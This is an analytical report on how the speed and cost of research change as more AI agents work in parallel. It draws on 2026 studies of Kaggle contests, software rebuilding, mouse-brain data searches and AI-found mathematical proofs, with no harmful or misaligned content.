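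Much longer runs gave similar results. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 30 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Eight agents running on Gemini 3.0 Pro had one GPU each. Whenever an agent finished a solution, a coordinating program gave it a good earlier solution to modify, or two to combine. After 72 hours, the agents' solutions ranked ahead of 76% of human entries on average. When the eight agents instead wrote every solution from scratch, without seeing earlier ones, they ranked ahead of 65%, compared with 64% for a single agent that built on its own earlier work. Without sharing, the seven extra GPUs saved time at first but added almost nothing to the final result.

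Sharing can also reduce the variety of ideas. The kernel-writing tests in *AReaL-RSI* also included four agents that worked separately for an hour each. Agents that shared their findings produced faster code than the separate agents in five of seven comparisons. In the other two, both with GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker of the two models, their code was 31% and 13% slower. When agents that shared findings also had specialised roles, their code was faster than the separate agents' code in all seven comparisons, with running times 2 to 28% shorter. It is a reasonable guess that the roles preserved variety, but each comparison rests on one run and nobody measured how varied the ideas were.

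The choice of model mattered more than how the agents were organised. On seven kernels, a lone agent running on Luna achieved an average speedup of 1.7 times, and a team running on Luna, with an hour for each member, achieved 2.3 times. A lone agent running on the stronger GPT-6 Astra achieved 6.3 times.

Running several independent searches is an easy way to get variety. In *From Search to Research*, Deng, Cai and colleagues (2026) used 50 finance tasks in which an agent designs a factor, a formula that ranks shares by expected return. They compared one search of ten steps with five independent searches of two steps, keeping whichever of the five did best on the data available to the agents. They then scored the chosen factors on later market data.

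| Model | One search of ten steps | Best of five searches of two steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 83.4 | 89.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 68.0 | 73.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 56.0 | 61.6 |

The short searches could also run in parallel and finish in roughly a fifth of the time. A single search by DeepSeek's model averaged only 65 after three steps, so most of the gain probably came from choosing among very different starts. This is encouraging for a fleet, but only if an early test can identify a good start. The result also comes from a very small budget of steps. Two steps are enough to write a decent factor, whereas Fable 5 needed days of experiments that built on one another to make its later improvements on the speedrun. Nobody has compared five searches of 200 steps with one of 1,000.

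### Sessions that have gone on too long

A problem within each agent's session can cause a plateau that looks like a sign of too many agents. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* compared one agent with teams of four at equal cost on four tasks. All the agents ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each run cost $20, or $40 on the kernel task, and the table gives the average of three runs.

| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Four agents that communicate and restart |
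|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle puzzle, thousands of points (higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Grid puzzle (higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Kernel, clock cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Autoresearch (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

Even where four separate agents did better than one, their progress usually slowed well before the money ran out. Before its first restart, the communicating team's progress flattened too, with the team 13% ahead of the separate agents on the grid puzzle and slightly behind them on the rectangle puzzle.

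The reason seems to be each agent's record of its earlier attempts, which it rereads before making a new one. As that record grew, the agents made smaller changes and reasoned less. On the rectangle puzzle, the team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines of code to 30, and its reasoning fell from about 28,000 tokens per proposal to 7,000. On the kernel task, lone agents ended 532 of 763 turns without proposing anything, nearly always because they concluded that no further progress was possible. Those turns used two thirds of the money. One agent decided it had reached the practical limit at 1,710 cycles, but the restarted team got down to 1,077.

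A restart discards every session and every solution except the best one, and four new agents begin from that. Little useful work is lost, because the best solution already contains most of the successful ideas. In one kernel run, the team had reached 1,201 cycles and was improving by only a few cycles at a time. After a restart, which made larger changes more likely, one agent tried a completely different way of reading data. Its first attempt was worse, at 1,409 cycles, and its second only matched the starting point. It then borrowed a trick from another agent's code, which brought it to 1,136 cycles.

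To separate the effect of restarting from the effect of more time, the researchers took stalled runs on the rectangle puzzle and let every agent make 30 more proposals, either in its old session or in a new one. Continuing the old sessions improved the score by less than 2% in every arrangement. Starting new sessions improved it by 4.5% for a lone agent, 7.0% for four separate agents and 9.2% for a communicating team, and cost little more than half as much. The team's gain varied a lot across its three runs.

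Restarting also helped the lone agent, so part of the plateau was not caused by the number of agents. The main comparison doesn't include a lone agent that restarts throughout its budget, so it is unclear how much of the results in the table's final column comes from having four agents. An institute should try restarting the agents it has before it pays for more.

This advice seems to conflict with the crew of nine, whose agents used a list of failed ideas to avoid repeating them. Both practices may be useful, since a short list can keep an agent from repeating a failed idea without making it reread hundreds of failed attempts, but neither study tested that combination.

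### The cost of coordination

In January 2026, Google published an early attempt to measure when teams of agents help. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes tests of 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On a financial analysis benchmark, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent because its agents could study revenue, costs and competitors at the same time. On a planning benchmark where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than one agent. According to Google, communication broke up the reasoning and left too little capacity for the task itself.

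Those percentages are outdated because they come from old models, and none of the four benchmarks involved machine-learning experiments. The distinction between divisible and sequential work is still useful, though autoresearch involves both. Agents can test separate changes at the same time, but the best next change depends on which earlier ones they have kept.

Google also found that agents working separately amplified individual errors 17 times, compared with about four times for teams with a coordinator. A reliable automatic score gives research agents some protection, because a bad idea usually fails its test. In the Kaggle experiments, one agent that submitted its work to a hidden test did as well as eight agents that reported their own scores. The eight agents ranked ahead of 57% of human entries after a day.

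The time lost to coordination is easier to see with robots. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) paired each coding agent with a two-armed robot and had the agents develop control programs for the robots. With one robot, learning to push a T-shaped block into place took about five hours, and learning to insert pins into small holes took more than an hour and a half. With eight robots, the block task took about two hours and the pin task about 40 minutes.

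As the fleet grew, each robot spent a smaller share of its time moving, because its agent spent longer reading and summarising the other agents' work. Token use stayed roughly in proportion to fleet size up to four agents, then rose sharply at eight. Adding agents also increased the total tokens needed for a successful program much more than it reduced the time. Eight agents could therefore be a worse choice than four for anyone with a fixed budget for inference compute, even though eight finish sooner.

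### Waiting for hardware

Robots also make it obvious that hardware limits how many agents can test ideas. A ninth agent without a robot could have suggested ideas to the others but not tested any. GPUs limit software agents in the same way, although agents can take turns using them.

Gao and colleagues kept the same crew of agents on autoresearch and changed only the number of GPUs. The average time per experiment fell from 9.7 minutes with one GPU to 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four, a 2.2-fold speedup from one GPU to four. Amdahl's law fits these figures if about 30% of the work is serial, which would cap the speedup at a little over three times, however many GPUs were added. The serial part is mostly the agents' reasoning and file handling between training runs. Gao and colleagues regard it as a weakness of their software that they could reduce by letting each GPU start the next experiment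 as soon as it is free.

The Kaggle system's agents already run asynchronously, so a nine-hour training run on one GPU does not delay work on the other seven. The table shows the average percentage of human entries that the agents outranked.

| Agents, each with one GPU | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

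Four agents took three hours to reach the level one agent reached in 24, an eightfold speedup from four times the hardware. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a group is less likely to get stuck because several agents can develop the same solution in different directions. The averages have standard errors of three to four percentage points, so the true speedup could be closer to fourfold.

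The next four agents added almost nothing after the first day, probably because they mostly found solutions that the first four would have found anyway. Every agent had its own GPU, so a shortage of GPUs can't explain the result. The agents also hadn't reached the limit of what was possible, since eight agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.5 after 24 hours.

Gao and colleagues recommend using only enough experimenters to keep the GPUs busy, then adding analysts until the proposals stop becoming more varied. Repeated proposals and rediscovered failures suggest that a team is too large. If one family of ideas fills the experiment queue, another analyst may help.

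### From nine agents to three hundred

None of these studies tested more than 14 agents, so any figure for 300 is an extrapolation. The measured speedups can be converted into parallel returns exponents, but they reflect added hardware as well as added agents.

| Result to reach | Change in team size | Speedup | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pushes a block into place | 1 to 8 | 2.5 times | 0.44 |
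| Robot inserts pins | 1 to 8 | 2.3 times | 0.39 |
| One agent's 24-hour level on Kaggle | 1 to 4 | about 8 times | about 1.5 |
| Four agents' 24-hour level on Kaggle | 4 to 8 | about 1 time | about 0 |

The Kaggle exponent falls from above 1 to about zero within a single study. Random variation explains some of that, but one exponent can't describe both the first few agents and the later ones. The robot results are also hard to extend to larger numbers. An exponent of 0.4 implies that 300 robots would take about nine minutes to learn to insert pins. In that time, the agents would have to write programs, train them and complete 50 insertions in a row.

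Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to their results for one to eight agents. If N is the number of agents and t the time in hours, the average percentage of human entries beaten is

100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1)

After 24 hours, the formula predicts 74% for eight agents, 85% for 300 and 92% for 300,000. Going from eight agents to 300 would add about 11 points, while switching from Gemini 3.0 to 3.1 added almost ten points with no additional agents. The formula may also overestimate the gain from large fleets, since it predicts four points from going from four agents to eight, but the measured gain was 0.6.

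The formula can also be used to divide a fixed number of GPU-hours between more agents and more time. With 7,200 GPU-hours, the predicted best split is 62 agents working for nearly five days, which should beat 86% of entries. Running 300 agents for one day would use the same GPU-hours and should beat 85%. If the formula is right, an institute in a hurry would lose very little by running 300 agents. However, this is a large extrapolation, and it assumes that 300 agents could share solutions as well as eight did.

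A few hundred agents would probably have to share their work differently. If every agent reads every other agent's work, eight agents have 56 sets of notes to read, and 300 have 89,700. A central record of the best solutions avoids most of that reading, but it could make idea collapse worse. The first experiments would be especially wasteful, because on autoresearch, 300 agents with a GPU each would run 300 experiments before any had a result to learn from. The nine-agent crew reached its best score in about 45 experiments.

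These results are also hard to compare with those of a human team. Most of the studies compare agents only with other agents. The Kaggle contests include human entries, but the rankings don't show how long people worked on them, and the models may have seen winning solutions during training.

The results are much easier to apply if an institute has many separate problems. It could divide 300 agents into 75 teams of four, about the size these experiments tested, and give each team its own problem, its own GPUs and a reliable way to score its results. The institute would complete more projects than a single team of four could in the same time, but it would not finish any one of them sooner.

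## From one agent to a thousand on work that divides easily

The largest team in those experiments had 14 agents. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested fleets of up to 1,024, which covers the whole range of a modest fleet. The agents rebuilt existing software, a task that divides more easily than tuning a single training script because different agents can write different parts of a large program at the same time.

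### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

The tasks come from ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 programs. Agents receive a program that they can run but not read. They try inputs, look at the outputs, and write new code that behaves the same way. They have six hours and no internet access. The benchmark then compiles their code and scores it by the share of hidden tests it passes.

Zhan and colleagues chose the five hardest programs. FFmpeg converts video and audio, gromacs simulates molecules, pandoc converts documents between formats, ctags indexes source code, and the PHP interpreter runs code written in the PHP language. Pandoc, the smallest, has about 104,000 lines of code, and the PHP interpreter has 2.8 million.

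All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of them was in charge. Each received the same instructions and repeated five steps:

1. Read the current code and the other agents' messages, and run the original program to find something that the new one cannot do yet.
2. Claim that piece of work on a shared board, and settle any overlap with another agent by direct message.
3. Write the code in a private copy.
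4. Run the original and the new program on the same inputs and compare the results.
5. Merge the code into the shared version, post a short summary, and start again.

Agents also posted confirmed facts and failed ideas on the board so others would not repeat the work. Most entries were limited to 100 characters, but reading the full board still returned only the latest 2,000 entries, about two for each agent in the largest fleet. Agents had to search for anything older.

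The agents divided the labour in ways nobody had planned. In the fleet of 128, agents chose reviewers who had worked on similar code, and two agents agreed on a merging procedure that others copied. In the fleet of 1,024, several agents specialised in merging other agents' work. An agent with finished code would contact a few of these specialists and hand the code to the first that replied. These examples come from the agents' logs, and Zhan and colleagues did not test how much such habits contributed to the scores.

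### What each doubling added

After six hours, the average share of tests passed across the five programs rose from 19.31% with one agent to 20.68% with 8, 26.52% with 32 and 28.78% with 128. Only pandoc had a run with 1,024 agents, and its share rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128 and 55.06% with 1,024. The table shows what the added agents contributed.

| Change in fleet size | Points gained | Points per doubling | Extra agents per extra point |
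|---|---|---|---|
| Five programs, 1 to 8 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Five programs, 8 to 32 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Five programs, 32 to 128 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 42 |
| Pandoc, 1 to 128 | 17.1 | 2.4 | 7 |
| Pandoc, 128 to 1,024 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 217 |

Zhan and colleagues give no costs, but if each agent costs the same, the cost of an extra point stayed about the same up to 32 agents and then rose tenfold. Anthropic reported a cost of $4 per agent-hour for its ten alignment failures. At that rate, an agent would cost $24 for six hours, and an extra point would cost about $100 between 8 and 32 agents, $1,000 between 32 and 128, and $5,200 between 128 and 1,024 on pandoc.

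The small gain from the first eight agents is surprising, since the first few extra agents usually help most. Coordination may have taken more time than so few agents could make up, or the result may be due to chance, which is hard to rule out because the paper gives no margin of error. Pandoc also gained more than the other four programs. Its score rose by 17 points between 1 and 128 agents, compared with an average of 7.6 for the others. The 1,024-agent run therefore used the program most likely to show a large benefit from adding agents.

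However, the largest fleet had less total working time than its size suggests. Zhan and colleagues staggered the starts so that the agents wouldn't all claim the same work, launching one every 30 seconds for the first hour and one every three seconds after that. The last of the 1,024 agents began after about an hour and three quarters, and the average agent worked for 4.7 hours.

Nobody ran 300 agents, but this is one of the few cases where 300 falls between two measured sizes. If each doubling between 128 and 1,024 agents raised the pass rate by the same amount, 300 agents would pass about 52.6% of pandoc's tests. That would be nearly 90% of the improvement from one agent to 1,024, with less than a third of the agents.

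The fleets also reached easier scores sooner. On pandoc, the 128-agent fleet had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check, though only 60 of its agents had started by then. The 32-agent fleet had done so by one hour and the 8-agent fleet by an hour and a half. The lone agent was still below 30% after two hours, so the largest of these fleets was at least four times as fast. Reaching 30% took roughly 12 agent-hours for the fleet of 8, 28 for the fleet of 32 and 15 for the fleet of 128. Checks half an hour apart are too coarse to rank these figures, but the largest fleet doesn't seem to have used many extra agent-hours to reach 30% sooner. It did so only when it went on to the harder tests.

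### How far rebuilding software resembles research

Some of this work is like research. The agents investigate a system they can't see into, guess a rule and test the guess. They also write a lot of code, which is a large part of AI research.

An experiment in Zhan and colleagues' study takes seconds and needs hardly any computing power, whereas an AI researcher may wait hours for a training run. The agents know that a solution exists and can compare every attempt with it, and nobody has to decide which question is worth asking. The original programs are also open source, so the model has probably seen much of their code in training. Zhan and colleagues did not test a human team, so their results show how much faster many agents are than one, but not how much faster they are than human researchers.

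In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) uses simulations to study how fleets divide work. The paper describes a task as a set of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps of ten minutes each, and the longest chain of dependent steps is ten steps long. One agent needs almost a week. No fleet can finish in less than 100 minutes, because the chain takes that long. If 300 agents always take the next available step, they need at most 133 minutes, so adding more agents, however many, would save at most 33 minutes.

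Chai also separates two ways of scoring a fleet. *Coverage* is the share of steps that the agents finish, and *best score* is the highest value that any finished step reaches. ProgramBench measures coverage. If one agent makes pandoc read tables correctly and another fixes footnotes, the program passes the tests for both. The NanoGPT speedrun measures best score, so if 300 agents all find the same 1% improvement, the record improves by only 1%. A fleet can raise coverage much more easily than best score, as long as there are enough separate steps.

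### Searching data from mouse brains

Searching a large dataset well depends mostly on how much of it gets examined. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, published in October 2026, describes such a search, which OpenAI ran with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the Scripps Research institute.

PerturbAI had already built the dataset by disrupting 1,947 disease-associated genes in the brains of 74 mice and measuring gene activity in more than 7.7 million cells, according to *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data* (Orelli, March 2026). The effect of each disruption is a separate question, so an agent can investigate one gene without waiting for results on the others. *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the agents analysed how cells responded, searched the scientific literature for explanations,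 and combined their findings into a "reasoning atlas" that links genes, cell responses and possible biological mechanisms. Only the final step of combining the findings needs results from all the agents.

EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that the search used 1,946 agents and took 32 minutes. The researchers estimate that one person going through the disruptions and papers in turn would need months to a year, but they based this on assumed reading times and did not time anyone.

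Even if the estimate is right, individual agents did not work much faster than a person. Together they ran for about 1,040 agent-hours, equal to half a year of 40-hour weeks, which is within the range estimated for one person to do the work. Nearly all of the speedup would come from working in parallel. A fleet of 300 could do the same number of agent-hours in about three and a half hours. The time saved by the larger fleet hardly matters if the next step is a laboratory experiment that takes weeks.

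Biologists still had to judge the results. They compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which came from the fleet and which from a single agent. Of their 60 judgments, 45 favoured the fleet, 10 favoured the single agent and 5 were ties. On the largest workload, the fleet's report cited over 700 sources and the single agent's cited 11. But the biologists rated qualities such as novelty and the strength of the evidence, and an explanation can score well and still be wrong. For example, the agents found that disrupting the gene Dctn1 increased the activity of genes involved in making cholesterol. The researchers suggest a possible link between cholesterol transport and the loss of brain cells, which a laboratory still has to test.

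Checking could easily take longer than the search. An expert who spent one hour on the explanation for each of the 1,947 genes would need almost a year of full-time work for that alone.

A month earlier, Anthropic had run a similar search with 950 agents, just inside the modest range. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *AI新药摸到返老还童门槛？* (2026) that the agents spent 21 hours and 210 million tokens looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside an enzyme already known to biologists. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.

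Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that the system's function is still unknown. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents only general direction, but people did all the laboratory work. At the same rate, 300 agents would have finished the search in less than three days.

The same approach works with other large collections. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* analyzed 55,984 clinical trials and linked a drug's chances of progressing through trials to how specific its target is to certain cell types. The paper describes the system's results as hypotheses that need further testing.

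### Naam's case against very large fleets

After OpenAI announced a proof produced with ten thousand agents, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that agents working in parallel can finish many problems sooner, but that on hard problems the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs unless agents get much better at dividing up problems. The structure of machine-learning problems may also limit how far they can be divided.

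Naam supports this with two charts that compare the gains measured in experiments with parallel agents to the gains forecasters assume when they predict an intelligence explosion. Both charts scale each curve so that its gain from one to ten agents equals one. The first chart stops at 100 agents. The second extends the curves to a billion, where the forecasters' assumed gains are orders of magnitude above those extrapolated from the experiments. Naam warns that the data are limited and that the returns may change.

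The results from *Agensh* provide a test of this kind of extrapolation. The table shows them in Naam's units, beside two simple curves. The last column assumes equal gains per doubling for fleet sizes between the tested ones.

| Agents | Gain grows with the logarithm | Gain grows with the square root | Tests passed, five programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 14,600 | 35 at most |

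Up to 100 agents, the measured scores are close to a square-root curve, which means a parallel returns exponent of 0.5, the sort of value forecasters assume. Beyond 128 agents, the pandoc scores rise more slowly than a logarithm. A logarithmic curve through the results for 1 and 128 agents predicts a gain of another 7.3 points by 1,024 agents, but the fleet gained 4.1. If one system can appear to follow either curve depending on where the measurements stop, data up to 100 agents are of little use for predicting how a billion would perform.

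The limit of 35 in the last row points to another problem. No program can pass more than 100% of its tests, so this curve has to flatten, however capable the agents are. Forecasters' models describe the rate of research, which has no such maximum. Comparing the two will make large enough fleets look bad even if they are not.

Naam's narrower claim is better supported. On the five programs, agents beyond the first 32 added little to the final score, and a few hundred is well above 32. An institute can therefore conclude, without the extrapolation to a billion, that its last 200 copies may add very little on a single hard problem.

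### Whether communication adds ability

Better coordination might change the curve. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents that shared their findings with groups of the same size whose members worked alone. The agents played 25 puzzle games from the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finishes any of the games. A group succeeded if any member finished.

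| Group size | Games finished, working alone | Games finished, communicating | Lone agents needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

On one game, lone agents failed all 64 attempts, while teams of five finished it in 13 of 20. Having five chances instead of one is unlikely to explain the difference, because even if a lone agent had a 5% chance of finishing, at least one of five would succeed only 23% of the time. Giving a single agent five times as many moves didn't close the gap either. So communication let the teams solve a problem that their members could not solve separately, a kind of gain that Naam considers scarce.

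A second task was closer to AI research. Four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours to build the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The team whose agents could communicate got it down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four agents working alone reached 3,160. The best known human solution was 2,461 bytes. One member of the team found a compact design that reuses the same small set of filters nine times, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes. Each agent then worked on shrinking a different part. Later, an agent whose version had fallen behind combined it with a teammate's and took the lead. Settling on one idea helped here because the agents kept varying it.

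These gains have limits that matter for a larger fleet. Teams of five finished only four of the 25 games. When Park and colleagues split one agent's budget of moves among five agents, the team did worse than the single agent because no member could explore far enough to find anything worth sharing. On a set of programming tasks without a reliable way to rank unfinished solutions, two communicating agents did no better than two working separately. The largest team had five members, so the results don't show whether the advantage would keep growing with 300.

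Coordination also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) explains that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear answer, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as equals. In one of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to make a decision when the evidence they all held pointed to the wrong option and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that groups running on most model families chose correctly in 17 to 36% of runs, but groups running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the evidence was nearly always right.

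A research fleet could fail in the same way if one agent gets a surprising result and the others trust the consensus instead. The difference between models suggests that a newer model could make a fleet more useful without changes to its software.

### Better models, and the value of speed alone

Noah Smith, the economics writer who republished Naam's essay, is not sure how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving steadily. For example, teams of five Sonnet 4.6 agents finished 8% of the puzzle games, but Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark. An institute would have gained far more by switching models than by adding agents. A large laboratory also benefits from better models, and usually gets them first.

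Naam's argument is also compatible with a research speedup, which only requires getting results sooner. If 300 agents reach a result in a month that would take a good human team a year, the speedup is twelvefold, even if a single agent would have reached it eventually. Much of research can be sped up this way, including reading papers, writing code and checking many similar cases.

But most projects also contain steps that a fleet can't speed up. Suppose a team needs six months to analyse the mouse-brain data and another six to test the best leads in the laboratory. If 1,946 agents do the analysis in 32 minutes, the project takes six months instead of twelve, a twofold speedup. With 300 agents the analysis takes three and a half hours, and the speedup is still twofold. To gain more, the institute would need leads reliable enough that it could test fewer of them, and nobody has yet measured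 whether the agents' leads are that good.

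## Ten thousand agents on one proof, and proofs found with fewer

The proof that prompted Naam's essay is the clearest case of a very large group of agents solving a single hard problem. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model found it in 88 hours. Other famous problems have since been solved with a tiny fraction of the tokens, so it is unclear whether this one needed 10,000 agents.

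### How OpenAI divided and recombined the work

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, this question was one of six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The agents proved that a fluid can develop a singularity by constructing a vortex that spirals inwards and speeds up as it shrinks, while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

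OpenAI started on September 1, 2026, with all the open Millennium problems and a few others. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The official Navier–Stokes problem has two versions stating that the flow always stays smooth and two stating that it can break down. OpenAI gave the two kinds to separate groups, so some agents tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth while others tried to disprove it.

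OpenAI also set some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler solution to build on.

The groups first pursued different approaches. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from every group and write them into new prompts. The winning group worked from these prompts. This is a sensible defence against idea collapse, because the groups could develop separate approaches before they saw one another's. People decided when to pool the results and which problem to concentrate on, but OpenAI writes that the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own findings.

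After the agents had their proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to the Axios article *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at that price.

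### What the agents built on

Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working towards the same result. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster posted that they had found a singularity in the Euler equations. Scientific American reports that he also alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, replied that its model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means. The magazine adds that OpenAI's solution to the full problem did use a method similar to the pair's.

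OpenAI acknowledges that it began work after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It recognises that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force, while its agents solved the version without one.

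The agents' method also drew on earlier work. The Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa had been getting steadily better results on the problem, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026). RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected its announcement to recognise the contribution of Spanish researchers.

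Whoever deserves the credit, the agents had a head start. They could read published papers, and the rumour gave OpenAI a reason to think the problem was within reach and worth millions of dollars. The 88 hours are the time the agents took to finish a proof that people had already brought closer. They can't be used to calculate a research speedup, because no human team was timed on the same problem from the same starting point.

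### The same proof with 300 agents

If 10,000 agents worked for all 88 hours, they supplied 880,000 agent-hours. A fleet of 300 would need 2,933 hours, or about 122 days, to supply as many. That would still be fast for a problem that had been open for roughly 90 years.

The total of 880,000 agent-hours is probably too high, because many of the agents joined late. If the Euler result took the first 50 hours and the winning group reached its full size only after that, the group worked for about 380,000 agent-hours, which would take 300 agents about 53 days. The token count is consistent with either total, since it works out to about 41 tokens a second per agent for the higher one and 95 for the lower, both plausible speeds for a large model. But neither total includes the other groups that worked on Navier–Stokes, and some of their insights may have reached the winning group.

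Both conversions also assume that an agent-hour accomplishes as much in a large fleet as in a small one. But 10,000 copies of one model must have duplicated a lot of their search, and 300 copies would duplicate less. The table shows how much difference this makes for several values of the parallel returns exponent, starting from the full 880,000 agent-hours and $6.5 million.

| Parallel returns exponent | Time for 300 agents | Agent-hours | Cost |
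|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 122 days | 880,000 | $6.5 million |
| 0.7 | 43 days | 307,000 | $2.3 million |
| 0.5 | 21 days | 152,000 | $1.1 million |
| 0.3 | 10.5 days | 76,000 | $0.6 million |

If the exponent is 0.5, OpenAI spent an extra $5.4 million to get the proof about two and a half weeks sooner. That might be worth it to a company racing competitors, but few institutes would pay that much.

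The true figure could also be higher than 122 days. A smaller fleet works on fewer ideas at once, so its agents have fewer to combine. If 300 agents split evenly across four versions of the problem and five approaches to each, every approach gets 15 agents, far fewer than the group that solved the Euler problem. The fleet could try the approaches one after another instead, but it might abandon the right one too early.

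Only an experiment could settle this, and OpenAI doesn't report giving the same problem to a smaller group. It also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run, so some of the progress may have come from better agents rather than more of them.

The Euler result is more encouraging for a small institute. It took about 5,000 agent-hours, or 17 hours of work for 300 agents, which is less than 1% of the maximum for Navier–Stokes. A few hundred agents running the same model could have completed the step that led OpenAI to concentrate on Navier–Stokes.

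### Results from smaller efforts

In October, Anthropic published an even cheaper result. 3-SAT is the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Many computer scientists believed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with n, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential.

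An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic's statement doesn't give the number of agents, but one agent or a small team seems most likely given the token count. Ten thousand agents would have had 1,400 tokens each, or about two pages of text. Three hundred would have had 47,000 each, enough for about 20 minutes of writing at 41 tokens a second. A single agent writing at that speed would take four days. The tokens would cost $700 at the price Willison used. Navier–Stokes took about 9,300 times as many tokens.

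Anthropic describes in more detail another small effort, on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about this function. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which wrote hundreds of programs, tested their ideas against known values and reviewed one another's work. They found a new lower bound but did not prove the hypothesis. The two sessions together used 31 million tokens, which would cost about $1,550 at the same price.

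The second attempt, which succeeded, explored its ideas in much more depth than the first. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the speedrun results, where one long series of experiments beat many short ones.

It is harder to estimate the effort behind other results:

- In December, Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. The paper credits an internal Claude research model, a description that would fit one agent or thousands. The model had the proof on November 14, nine days after reading an OpenAI construction for a related, easier problem, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026).
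- In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old conjecture in algebra. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes a model at work during the World Cup final, but it is unclear whether this was one agent or several.
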